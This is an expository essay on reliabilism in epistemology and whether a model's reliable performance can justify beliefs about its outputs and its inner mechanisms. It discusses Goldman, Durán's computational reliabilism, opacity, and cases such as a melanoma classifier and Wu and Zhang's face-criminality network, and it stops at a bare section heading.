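# Reliabilism About AI Outputs and Knowledge of How Models Work

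## Reliabilism, opaque models and three kinds of claim about them

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Its best-known member, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight in daylight is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. Philosophers of science have since extended the theory to computer simulations and machine-learning models, because people rely on the outputs of these systems without being able to follow the computation behind them. If the theory is right, a doctor can be justified in believing a model's diagnosis while knowing nothing about how the model computes it. Whether reliability can also justify beliefs about how the model works is disputed. Discussing that question requires distinguishing several claims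 about models that are easy to confuse.

### Process reliabilism

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman 1979) is the classic statement of reliabilism. Goldman wanted to explain when a belief is justified without using terms such as "justified", "has good grounds" or "knows". He thought older proposals failed because they ignored where beliefs come from. One such proposal was that a belief is justified if it could not be false. Goldman's counterexample is a man called Nelson, who believes a complicated mathematical truth as a result of utterly confused reasoning. Nelson's belief could not be false, since mathematical truths hold necessarily, but it is plainly unjustified because of how he reached it.

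Goldman therefore compared the causes of beliefs. Confused reasoning, wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation lead to error much of the time, while perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly lead to truth. So he proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it. The proposal also fits the fact that justification comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far off, and beliefs formed from a good look at close range are wrong less often.

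Goldman defined a process as a procedure that turns inputs into outputs, which in his theory are beliefs. Reasoning takes other beliefs as inputs, so he asked only that it be conditionally reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are. The premises must themselves be justified. He also counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process, "though with some hesitation". Thermometers and computer models are outside the nervous system, so a philosopher who judges a belief by the reliability of an instrument is extending Goldman's theory. Computational reliabilism, Durán and Formanek's version for simulations and machine-learning models, is one such extension.

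A justified belief is not always knowledge. Goldman did not require a process to be perfect, so on his view a justified belief can be false, and nobody can know a falsehood. Even a true justified belief may fall short of knowledge, for instance when it is true by luck. Some reliabilists offer a theory of knowledge rather than of justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the simplest form, on which a person knows something if and only if she believes it, it is true, and a reliable process formed the belief.

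Suppose a woman reads 18 degrees off her kitchen thermometer without knowing why the liquid in the tube rises and falls. If the thermometer is accurate and she reads scales competently, a reliabilist who counts the instrument as part of the process will say that her belief about the temperature is justified. On this view, she does not have to know that the thermometer is accurate either. Goldman held that a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified, as when someone has long forgotten the good evidence that first convinced him.

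This makes the theory a form of externalism. Externalists allow justification to depend on facts that the believer cannot discover by reflection, such as the accuracy of her eyes or her instruments. Internalists explain justification by factors accessible to her own mind. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) describes a case, adapted from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, that tends to divide the two camps. A surgeon secretly implants a very accurate thermometer in the head of a man called Truetemp, together with a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp finds himself believing that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. The process is reliable, but he has no reason to think so, and Lehrer judged his belief unjustified.

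Truetemp knows neither how the device works nor that it is reliable. The woman in the kitchen may lack only the first kind of knowledge. If she remembers that her thermometer has agreed with the weather report for years, she has accessible evidence of its accuracy, and an internalist need not object to her ignorance of thermal expansion. Whether the user of an instrument must understand its inner workings is a separate issue, and a long-standing one in the philosophy of science, according to Humphreys (2008) in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*.

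Reliabilism must account for contrary evidence. If a neighbour tells the woman that her thermometer is broken, she seems to lose her justification even if the neighbour is mistaken and the thermometer is still accurate. Beddor explains that Goldman handled such cases by adding the condition that a reliable process justifies a belief only if nothing defeats that justification. How to define defeat in terms of reliability alone remains an open problem.

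Goldman described a reliable process as one with a "tendency" to produce true beliefs, and pointed out that the word has two readings. It can mean how often the process actually yields truths in the long run, or it can mean a propensity, which covers what the process would yield in situations that never arise. He left the theory vague on this point because ordinary thinking is vague on it too. People assume that the success rate they have observed will carry over to the long run and to other realistic situations.

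A good track record does not always carry over to new situations. Suppose that the kitchen thermometer has been right on a thousand mornings, all of them between 0 and 30 °C. If the liquid inside is mercury, which freezes at about −39 °C, the thermometer would be useless in a Siberian winter, and nothing in its record would reveal this. A track record covers only the situations that happened to come up, so treating it as evidence of a propensity requires a further assumption about the situations that did not. Reliabilists therefore speak of a high ratio of true to false beliefs within some relevant domain of situations, and they disagree about how to specify the domain.

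Reliabilists also have to specify the type of process that produced a belief, which has turned out to be harder. Beddor gives an example adapted from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman. Smith looks out of her window one sunny Tuesday afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near her house. Her belief came from perception, but also from vision, vision in good light, vision on a Tuesday afternoon, and vision while wearing clean shoes. All of these descriptions are correct, but the types of process they describe may differ in reliability. The generality problem is that "the reliability of the process" has no definite value until someone says which type of process the belief came from. Goldman had already seen that a type so narrow that it has only one instance would be either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

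Some philosophers answer that common sense picks out the type. Jönsson (2013) showed people clips from television crime series and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. On twelve of the sixteen questions, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. Lyons (2019) uses cognitive science to identify the type with the algorithm that the mind runs and the psychological variables that affect how it runs, such as the allocation of attention. Beddor describes the debate as still open.

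### Neural networks and opacity

The models at issue here are mostly neural networks. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, describe the basic design. A network consists of many simple units, or artificial neurons, in layers. A neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, usually a non-linear one, to the sum. In symbols,

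a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and a is the neuron's activation, which it passes on to the next layer. (Most networks also add a constant to the sum.) In an image classifier the first layer receives the pixels and the last gives a score for each possible label. The weights normally stay the same from one image to the next once training is over, while the activations change with every image.

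Training sets the weights automatically. In its ordinary form, a program feeds the network examples that people have labelled with the right answer, compares each output with that answer, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. According to Buijsman and Durán, networks usually have millions of weights, and the largest have trillions. Developers set aside some of the labelled examples only for testing how the finished model does on new cases. These examples are the held-out test set, and the share the model gets right is its test accuracy.

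A skin cancer classifier that Sullivan discusses in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* will be the example from here on. Esteva and colleagues developed it in 2017 to tell melanoma from healthy moles. They trained it on images that people had labelled, and it outperformed dermatologists on new images. But it is accurate only on white skin because of bias in the training data, and a test set with the same bias would not reveal this.

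Buijsman and Durán take a similar case in climate science from Rasp and colleagues (2018), whose network learned to reproduce part of a physical climate model. The network scored highly in testing but failed at temperatures above those in its training data, in this case when sea-surface temperature rose by more than 4 kelvin. A modeller studying a warming climate cares about exactly those temperatures, so the difference between a track record and a propensity matters in practice.

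A person can have all the weights of such a network on disk and still be unable to say how it sorts images. The usual term for this is epistemic opacity. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could not know them all. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because no one could examine and justify every step of the computation.

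Under this definition, a process is opaque to anyone who is ignorant of even one relevant element, so many processes qualify. Much depends on what counts as relevant, and Humphreys says only that this varies with the kind of process. His example is a mathematical proof, in which one reader may regard a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. The kitchen thermometer is opaque to its owner if the expansion of the liquid matters to the justification of her belief, but Humphreys leaves that question about instruments open.

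A system can also be opaque in different ways, depending on what a person doesn't know about it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Programmers can implement the same algorithm in many ways, so a person may know the algorithm without understanding the code. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For example, someone who knows only the algorithm and the code will not discover that a damaged image file caused a wrong diagnosis.

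Creel adds that every trained network involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that results from it. The developers of the melanoma classifier know the training algorithm because they chose it, but they don't have an account of the procedure the trained weights carry out in terms a person can follow.

### Claims about outputs, reliability and mechanism

Suppose a clinic runs a photograph of a patient's mole through the classifier and gets the output "melanoma". The claim that this output is correct is an output claim. The best evidence for or against it is a biopsy, which supplies the ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the classifier. Without a biopsy, the doctor has to judge the claim indirectly, from how well the classifier does on similar photographs and what else she knows about the patient.

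A reliability claim is the more general claim that the classifier tends to give correct outputs over a stated range of inputs, such as clinic photographs of moles on white skin. The evidence comes from black-box validation, in which testers compare outputs with known answers without using the model's weights or activations. They usually start with a held-out test set and extend the range with photographs from other hospitals or cameras. The claim is of little use without a stated range, because a classifier that is reliable on white skin may be unreliable on darker skin.

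The claim also has to specify which outputs it covers. In an invented example, a clinic examines 10,000 moles, 100 of which are melanomas, and the classifier is right about nine in ten melanomas and nine in ten healthy moles. It correctly labels 90 of the melanomas, but it also labels 990 healthy moles "melanoma". Over all 10,000 moles it is right 90% of the time, but only 90 of its 1,080 "melanoma" outputs are right, which is about 8%. So a doctor who believes one of these outputs has used a process that is 90% reliable if the process is "believing the classifier", and 8% reliable if it is "believing the classifier when it reports melanoma". Choosing between these descriptions is an instance of the generality problem, and the choice determines whether a reliability claim gives much support to the output claim that the doctor cares about.

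A mechanism claim concerns the internal states and operations that produce the outputs. An example is the claim that certain neurons in a middle layer respond to ragged borders and that their activations raise the score for melanoma. The evidence that bears directly on such a claim comes from the network's weights and activations, from probes (small models trained to read a property from the activations), and from interventions, in which researchers change an internal state and see how the output changes. Reliabilists and their critics disagree about whether a long record of correct outputs can also support a mechanism claim.

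The truth of each claim is largely independent of the truth of the others. If a classifier is right nine times in ten, the reliability claim can be true while a given output claim is false. An engineer may know exactly why a worthless classifier goes wrong, so a mechanism claim can be true of a model even when no useful reliability claim is.

### Claims about the phenomenon

The claims so far are all about the classifier or its outputs. The claim that melanomas tend to have ragged borders is about skin, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has built a classifier. People often hope to learn such things from models, and they may assume that an accurate model must reflect something true about its subject.

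*How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022) describes a hospital study in which researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at risk of dying, so that the others could recover at home. An opaque neural network was the most accurate of the models they tried. A simpler model, trained on the same data but with rules the researchers could read, gave patients with asthma a very low risk of death because hospitals put these patients straight into intensive care. The low risk was accurate for patients who received that care, but it was badly wrong as a claim about how dangerous pneumonia is to people with asthma, and using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably picked up the same pattern, and they did not put the network into use.

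The general distinction between understanding how a model works and using it to understand a phenomenon comes from Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. Her main illustration is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model is easy to understand, but using it to understand why actual cities are segregated requires evidence that preferences of this sort drive people's moves, and there was none when Schelling published it. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

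Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding phenomena with machine-learning models. Many implementation details make no difference to that understanding. For example, a climate scientist whose model computes factorials does not have to know which of two standard procedures it uses. Sullivan also compares the melanoma classifier with a network that Wang and Kosinski (2018) built to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The two networks are about equally opaque, but medical research independently supports the connection between a mole's appearance and melanoma, while the supposed connection between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. She therefore thinks the melanoma classifier offers more understanding of its subject.

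Others think opacity matters more. Buijsman and Durán report that, according to Srećković and colleagues (2022), machine-learning models find only correlations, and opacity prevents scientists from seeing which correlations the models use, so they cannot design experiments to look for the causes behind them. Sullivan does not claim that one can learn about a phenomenon from a model while knowing nothing of what the model responds to. In her paper on inductive risk, she recognises an "internal" opacity problem alongside the external one of linking model and world. Scientists have to extract from a trained network the dependencies on which its outputs rest, and check that what they extract is faithful to how the network works. A researcher who hopes to learn from the classifier which visible features go with melanoma therefore needs a true mechanism claim as well as the medical evidence.

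## Computational reliabilism and belief in a model's output

Durán and Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, a theory about output claims, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They were responding to the sceptical worry that people have no clear reason to believe the result of an opaque computation if nobody can check its steps. They argued that people can justifiably believe the result of a reliable computation even if they cannot follow it. Their paper was about computer simulations, and Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning.

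### The 2018 theory

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) quotes the original formula. Let S be a person, p a proposition about the results of a simulation, and m a reliable computational process. If S believes p at a time t as a result of m, then S is justified in believing p at t. "Reliable" has the same sense as in Goldman's theory.

Durán and Formanek also put the idea in terms of probability, in a passage that Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply to medicine. It compares a reliable system with an unreliable one that has produced good results by luck:

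P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system, lucky so far).

The inequality sets a low bar, since a system that is right 60% of the time satisfies it when the alternative is tossing a coin. A user also can't use it to find out which kind of system she has, because both kinds may have done well so far.

Durán and Formanek listed four sources of evidence that a program is reliable. The first is verification and validation. Verification compares the program's solutions with known solutions, and validation compares its results with experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact of, say, a poor idealisation. The third is a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which helps programmers judge which techniques work. The fourth is experts'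 judgement of the system and its results. In Durán and Jongsma's example, hospital staff use a program, dose-AI, to calculate doses of chemotherapy. If the program is reliable, the staff are justified in believing that a dose is right without knowing how the program calculated it.

The formula requires only that S's belief result from m. But Schmidt and Blatt point out that Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, also expected people to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. They therefore read the theory as a hybrid of externalism and internalism, in which the process's actual reliability supplies an external justification and the user's reasons supply an internal one. A doctor might believe every output of an excellent diagnostic model without having seen any test results for it or heard an expert's opinion of it. Like Truetemp with his implanted thermometer, she would satisfy the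 formula but lack the required reasons. Schmidt and Blatt accept the requirement for reasons because they think the theory should guide action. Someone deciding whether to trust a system cannot check its actual reliability from outside her own point of view, so she has to rely on reasons.

### Justification by transparency and by reliability

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) develops the theory for machine learning by contrasting it with the view that justification comes from transparency. One of his examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and research papers for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. It picked baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A defender of transparency would justify belief in this output by tracing how the system reached it, for instance through its knowledge graph, a network of recorded relations between diseases, genes and drugs.

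Durán states the two views as definitions, which come to the following:

- **Definition 1 (transparency).** S is justified in believing an algorithm's output just in case (a) someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm arrived at the output, and (b) S has reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path.
- **Definition 2 (computational reliabilism).** S is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true most of the time. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the algorithm in accordance with a range of reliability indicators.

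Durán uses "true" loosely, to cover outputs that are scientifically valid or that represent a fact, and asks only that they be adequate for the purpose at hand. The preprint of the chapter, *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025), has "reliable algorithm" where the book has "reliable algorithmic system". The book's wording makes it clearer that Durán is assessing the practices around a program as well as the program.

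Definition 1 is a poor statement of what defenders of transparency want, because it does not require the path to be a good one. The readable pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk, and researchers could see which rule was responsible. By Definition 1 they were justified in believing the rating, but seeing the rule gave them a reason to distrust the rating. A mechanism claim supports an output claim only if there is also reason to think the mechanism tends to give correct answers.

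Definition 2 has a different gap. It has no counterpart to clause (b), so it doesn't require S to have any reasons. This fits Durán's description of his theory as externalist, but it omits the requirement that Schmidt and Blatt found in the 2018 paper. The definition is also stronger than the 2018 formula, which gave only a sufficient condition for justification and so allowed for other sources.

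Durán and Jongsma give another argument against relying on transparency. Suppose researchers use a second algorithm to explain an opaque skin cancer classifier, and it relates a mole's size, shape and colour to the classifier's label. The researchers now have to believe that the explanation is faithful, and the second algorithm may be as opaque as the classifier. Durán and Jongsma conclude that someone must first show the second algorithm to be transparent. An explanation does need its own support, but it is odd for reliabilists to require transparency, since by their own theory a reliable explaining algorithm should be enough.

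### Three types of reliability indicator

In his chapter, Durán develops the four sources from 2018 into three broad types of indicator. He compares them to the grounds for relying on a microscope: its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists are competent to challenge their observations.

Technical indicators concern how well the algorithm performs and how its developers built it. They include accuracy on test data, tolerance of new kinds of data, the curation of the training set and the choice of architecture. Past failures matter too, and Durán's example is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its developers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent an overdose when the software failed.

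Scientific indicators concern the connection between an algorithm and established knowledge. Durán asks whether the developers drew on the relevant experts and whether the program's categories make sense in the field where people will use it. For example, a definition of health as having normal biological measurements will not suit a community that considers anyone who has had a blood transfusion unhealthy. Durán dismisses algorithms without such connections as "just a bunch of data analysis". He imagines a version of BenevolentAI that recommends a drug from patterns in data alone. Researchers should not take its recommendation at face value, but they could come to believe it after comparing it with what they know about COVID-19 and running clinical trials.

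Expertise can also be local. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was developed in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. Durán infers that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. This inference holds only if the local doctors were right, which agreement rates alone cannot establish.

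Social indicators come from wider scrutiny of an algorithm and its outputs, including replication attempts and debates among scientists. After BenevolentAI's developers announced baricitinib, a researcher named Favalli warned that the drug could weaken the body's antiviral response and harm patients with poor immunity. The team largely accepted the warning, and research on the drug continued. The debate was useful because it brought in evidence about the immune system that was relevant to whether the output was correct. Agreement without such evidence would be a much weaker reason to believe the output.

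The melanoma classifier could do well on some of these indicators and badly on others. Its accuracy in testing and the medical research behind it count in its favour, but dermatologists whose patients have darker skin would have good reason to object. Durán admits that he has not settled how much weight each indicator should have or what to do when they conflict. He does think that good technical performance is necessary for reliability but not sufficient, even together with the scientific indicators.

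It is not always clear whether an indicator makes an algorithm reliable or is only evidence that it is. Labelling the training images carefully makes a classifier more accurate. Testing it on new images doesn't change the classifier, but gives people a reason to believe it is accurate. Durán counts both as indicators and declines to take a firm position on how they confer reliability. This ambiguity matters in his main example.

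### Wu and Zhang's classifier of faces

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang published *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, in which they tried to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55. The 1,126 photographs of non-criminals came from the internet. Of the 730 photographs of "criminals", the authorities had published 330, which showed wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest. Wu and Zhang cropped the photographs to the face, converted them to greyscale and trained four kinds of classifier on them. They tested each kind by cross-validation, splitting the photographs into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the remaining one, and repeating this until every part had served as the test. A convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition,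 performed best.

Durán reports that this network classified faces correctly about 95% of the time, but the original paper gives its accuracy as 89.51%. The 95% figure comes from a different measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which was 0.9540.

The network gives each photograph a score and labels the man a criminal if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more criminals but mislabels more non-criminals. The ROC curve plots the share of criminals caught against the share of non-criminals mislabelled at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen criminal has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal. AUC therefore measures how well the network ranks people, while accuracy measures how often its labels are right at one threshold.

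AUC and accuracy can differ greatly. A network that gave every criminal a higher score than every non-criminal would have an AUC of 1. The same network would be right about only 730 of the 1,856 men, or 39%, if its threshold were so low that it labelled everyone a criminal. Durán's slip does not damage his argument, since he holds that no level of accuracy would have been enough. But the actual network made more than twice as many errors as his figure implies, and a program that labelled every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

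Wu and Zhang wanted to rule out overfitting, which happens when a classifier learns accidental features of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. They repeated the experiments with randomly assigned labels. Average accuracy dropped to 48%, and they concluded that only an intrinsic difference between the two sets of faces could explain the original results.

The random-label test is much weaker than they thought. When labels are random, the training photographs contain no information about the test labels, so any classifier will score about 50%, whether or not it overfits. Random labelling also breaks every connection between the labels and the images, including those that have nothing to do with crime, so the result would have been the same if the network had originally learned to distinguish police photographs from website photographs.

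That possibility is serious. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) explained that the criminals' photographs were government-issued portraits, whereas organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the others for their websites. They had tried to stop the network from exploiting differences between cameras, but they could not control for social class and expected the classifiers to do worse if they could. They also called it "a serious oversight" to have treated convictions as ground truth. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) attributes the high accuracies in this line of research to poor experimental design, in which irrelevant differences between images correlate with the labels.

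### Why Durán calls the classifier unreliable

Durán's objections are more general. Predictive success does not guarantee scientific merit, since Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. Researchers can also manufacture high accuracy by selecting convenient data and adjusting a network's settings, although Durán knows of no evidence that Wu and Zhang did so. Durán's main objection is that they used the categories "criminal" and "non-criminal" without connecting them to research on crime. What counts as a crime depends on the law, and the causes of crime are partly social and economic. Durán concludes that nobody is justified in believing a man is a criminal based on his face alone, however accurate the network is.

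This is hard to reconcile with Definition 2 as it stands. If a network were right about most people's criminality over an appropriate range of cases, its outputs would be true most of the time, which is what reliability is supposed to be. We could avoid this conflict by making the indicators requirements in their own right, so that an algorithm without scientific backing is unreliable no matter how often it is right, but then "reliable" would no longer mean what it means in Goldman's theory.

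A better reading uses Durán's view that reliability is a propensity and not merely a track record. Good results on 1,856 photographs from two kinds of source are a track record. Expecting the same results on other men requires some reason to think that faces and crime are connected outside this collection, and criminology provides none. On this reading, scientific indicators are evidence about whether past performance will continue.

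Wu and Zhang's own reply contains a simpler reason to distrust the network. Some journalists had assumed that a man whom it labelled a criminal was nine-tenths certain to be one. Wu and Zhang took the crime rate in China to be 0.36%, and they supposed that the network labels 89% of criminals and 7% of other men as criminals. By Bayes' theorem,

P(criminal | label "criminal") = (0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044.

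About 96% of the men with that label would be innocent, even though 93% of all the network's outputs would be correct on the same figures. As with the clinic's 10,000 moles, a process can be right most of the time while most of its positive verdicts are wrong, so Definition 2 needs to specify which outputs it is about.

The example is less successful as a criticism of transparency. Durán says that when Wu and Zhang appeal to their AUC, they justify the network's outputs by the functions that computed them, which would be circular. But an AUC is calculated from scores and known labels, so relying on it is black-box validation. Durán also describes the network as using traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curvature of the mouth. In the original paper, those measurements come from a separate analysis of the photographs. The network worked directly from the images, and Wu and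 Zhang gave no evidence that it used these traits. Durán concedes in a footnote that methods for explaining a network might reveal that it ignored scientifically relevant features of the images.

### The scope of the theory

The 2018 formula and Definition 2 both concern a model's results, not whether a doctor is justified in believing that the melanoma classifier responds to ragged borders. Some critics conclude that reliabilism cannot justify beliefs about anything beyond a model's performance.

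Durán describes his indicators as external to the algorithm, but facts about its inside must still be relevant, since the choice of architecture is one of his technical indicators. He also thinks BenevolentAI is better justified than its imaginary counterpart partly because its developers built causal relations between genes, diseases and drugs into it. The theory only removes the need to trace how an algorithm arrived at a given output. Durán and Jongsma even suggest adding transparency to the list of indicators.

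It is easier to know what developers built into some systems than into others. The designers of a knowledge graph can say which medical relations it contains, but the developers of the melanoma classifier cannot say which ones its trained weights contain. The scientific case for the classifier's reliability therefore rests mainly on medical knowledge about moles and on how the developers obtained the labels.

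This kind of justification is fallible and open to revision. Humphreys has objected that errors too rare to affect a system's success rate may still be serious. Durán accepts that indicators can lose their value as evidence of reliability when methods change, and that a system that keeps failing is no longer reliable.

### The people who use a model

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) argues that most users of machine learning are already reliabilists without realising it. It borrows an example from Feldman in which an expert birdwatcher and a novice both correctly believe that a bird is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Only the expert is justified, because the novice is guessing. The expert cannot fully explain how she recognises the bird, and Smart and colleagues think a well-trained bird classifier is in the same position.

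Their evidence for this is that people have widely adopted models despite their opacity. This adoption could have other explanations. A hospital that buys a classifier after reading trial results has accessible evidence of its accuracy, so an internalist could approve of the decision too. Other people may use a model because it is cheap or because their employer requires it.

Smart and colleagues also distinguish justified belief from morally justified decisions. COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime. Even if its scores were reliable, a prisoner could not argue with the program or present extenuating circumstances to it, and it could not be held responsible for a mistake. Smart and colleagues therefore want people to use such models alongside procedures for challenging outputs and assigning responsibility. Durán and Jongsma agree that a justified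 belief does not settle what to do. If an algorithm correctly finds that a premature baby is at raised risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

Schmidt and Blatt object that the 2018 formula attributes a person's belief to a computational process alone, although she has to read and interpret the output before she believes anything. They discuss a rescue robot that displays "door, 100%" when it recognises a door. An inexperienced operator may take this to mean that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the robot's limitations will be more cautious. The same output may therefore lead one operator to reliable beliefs about what is in front of the robot and the other to unreliable ones, even if the robot has a high success rate.

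Schmidt and Blatt also want the required level of reliability to depend on what is at stake. A mistaken radiation map could endanger the police and the public, so the robot that draws it should meet a very high standard. Most users cannot judge for themselves whether a system meets such a standard, so Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent certifiers do it, with access to a description of the system's main components and known problems. This brings back a modest transparency requirement, which they support with Alvarado's argument that one needs some idea of where errors might come from.

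Durán's more recent work does include the human. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply computational reliabilism to people and AI systems working together on predictions. A patient or regulator is justified in accepting the joint prediction if and only if the interaction that produced it is reliable. As an indicator of this they propose complementarity, which a team achieves on a set of cases when it makes smaller errors than either member alone:

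L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)},

where L is the average error, or some other measure of loss. If a dermatologist misdiagnoses 20% of moles, the classifier 15%, and the two together 10%, they have achieved complementarity.

Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity as evidence of reliability, not as what reliability consists in. It is not necessary for reliability, since nobody can improve on a perfect AI system, and a doctor who always defers to one would still form reliable beliefs. It is not sufficient either. If the dermatologist and the classifier were wrong 48% and 45% of the time, a joint error rate of 44% would count as complementarity, though still unreliable. A doctor also cannot use complementarity to check the diagnosis in front of her, because it can be calculated only afterwards, from cases with known answers.

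A record of complementarity is also hard to find. Ferrario and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, in which human-AI teams often did better than humans alone but on average did not beat their better member. In prediction tasks, they did significantly worse than that member. Keeping a doctor in the process therefore does not guarantee a more reliable diagnosis, and whether it helps has to be tested for the particular task and the people doing it.

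## The argument that reliabilism stalls at performance

Suppose the melanoma classifier does well on all of Durán's indicators. It is accurate on skin of every colour, hospitals in several countries have replicated the results, and dermatologists have found nothing to object to. A computational reliabilist will say that a doctor is justified in believing its labels. Yet the doctor and the developers may not know what the classifier responds to. A critic can complain that reliabilism stalls at performance, because it lets people use models without bringing them any closer to knowing how the models work.

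The complaint combines several claims, which are easier to assess as numbered steps:

1. Reliabilists justify belief in a model's outputs by the model's tendency to give true outputs and by external signs of that tendency.
2. Two models can be alike in this tendency, and in the signs of it, but work differently.
3. Knowing how a model works requires grounds that favour its actual mechanism over rival mechanisms.
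4. So the justification in step 1 does not support any mechanism claim.
5. An epistemology that is satisfied by reliability gives nobody a reason to look for the grounds in step 3.
6. So reliabilism cannot support progress in understanding models.

This is a reconstruction from the work of several authors, none of whom defends all six steps. Step 1 is Durán's position. Creel comes close to step 4, since she holds that observing the inputs and outputs of a completely opaque system is not enough to explain it. Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, defend a version of step 3, but theirs concerns explanations of natural phenomena. Scorzato (2024) comes nearest to step 6, arguing in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that complex models hinder scientific progress. None of these authors asserts step 5, which connects these concerns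 to reliabilism.

The argument has two conclusions. Step 4 is a logical claim about what a certain body of evidence supports, and step 6 is a methodological claim about what research influenced by a theory of justification can achieve. A reliabilist can accept step 4 and reject step 6.

### From performance to mechanism

Step 2 is certainly true of some programs. One program computes the factorial of 5 by multiplying 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 in order. Another first computes the factorial of 4, by the same method, and then multiplies by 5. The two programs agree on every input, so no test of their outputs could reveal which was which. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks with equal performance often differ in a similar way.

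Some of Durán's indicators concern how developers built a system, so step 2 is about models that are alike in those respects too, such as two networks that the same team trained on the same images from different random starting weights.

Bayes' theorem shows why performance cannot decide between some mechanisms. Let E be the classifier's test results, and let M₁ and M₂ be two hypotheses about how it works. Then

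P(M₁ | E) / P(M₂ | E) = [P(M₁) / P(M₂)] × [P(E | M₁) / P(E | M₂)].

Suppose M₁ is "it responds to ragged borders" and M₂ is "it responds to uneven colour". If these features nearly always occur together in the test photographs, a classifier of either kind would score about 90%. The last ratio is then 1, so the test does not change the odds.

But suppose M₃ is "it responds only to the mole's diameter", and such a classifier would score about 60%. A score of 90% on thousands of photographs practically rules M₃ out. Step 4 is therefore too strong, since evidence of performance can eliminate mechanisms that would have performed differently. It still can't distinguish between mechanisms that would have performed equally well, which is a serious limitation because M₁ and M₂ may perform differently on the next hospital's photographs.

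Philosophers of science recognize the same limitation when they distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe a mechanism that could have produced a result, from how-actually explanations, which describe the one that did. M₁ and M₂ are both how-possibly explanations of the classifier's success, and at most one is the whole truth. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) uses Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's related notion of functional understanding, which means knowing what something is supposed to do without knowing how it does it. A doctor who knows only that the classifier is reliable, and for which patients, has at best a functional understanding of it.

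Reliabilists can accept all of this, because their theory is about how beliefs come to be justified, not what the beliefs concern. If researchers have a reliable method for finding out what a network's neurons do, a reliabilist will say they are justified in believing the mechanism claims they reach with it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) extends computational reliabilism to explanation methods in this way. The explanation method, rather than the classifier, then has to be reliable, so it needs its own track record.

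The word "external" can obscure this reply. Durán's indicators are external to the algorithm, whereas externalism in epistemology concerns what is external to the believer's mind. A belief about the inside of a network can therefore have an externalist justification. Step 4 limits what a model's performance can support, not what a reliabilist can be justified in believing.

### Why Räz and Beisbart want to understand networks

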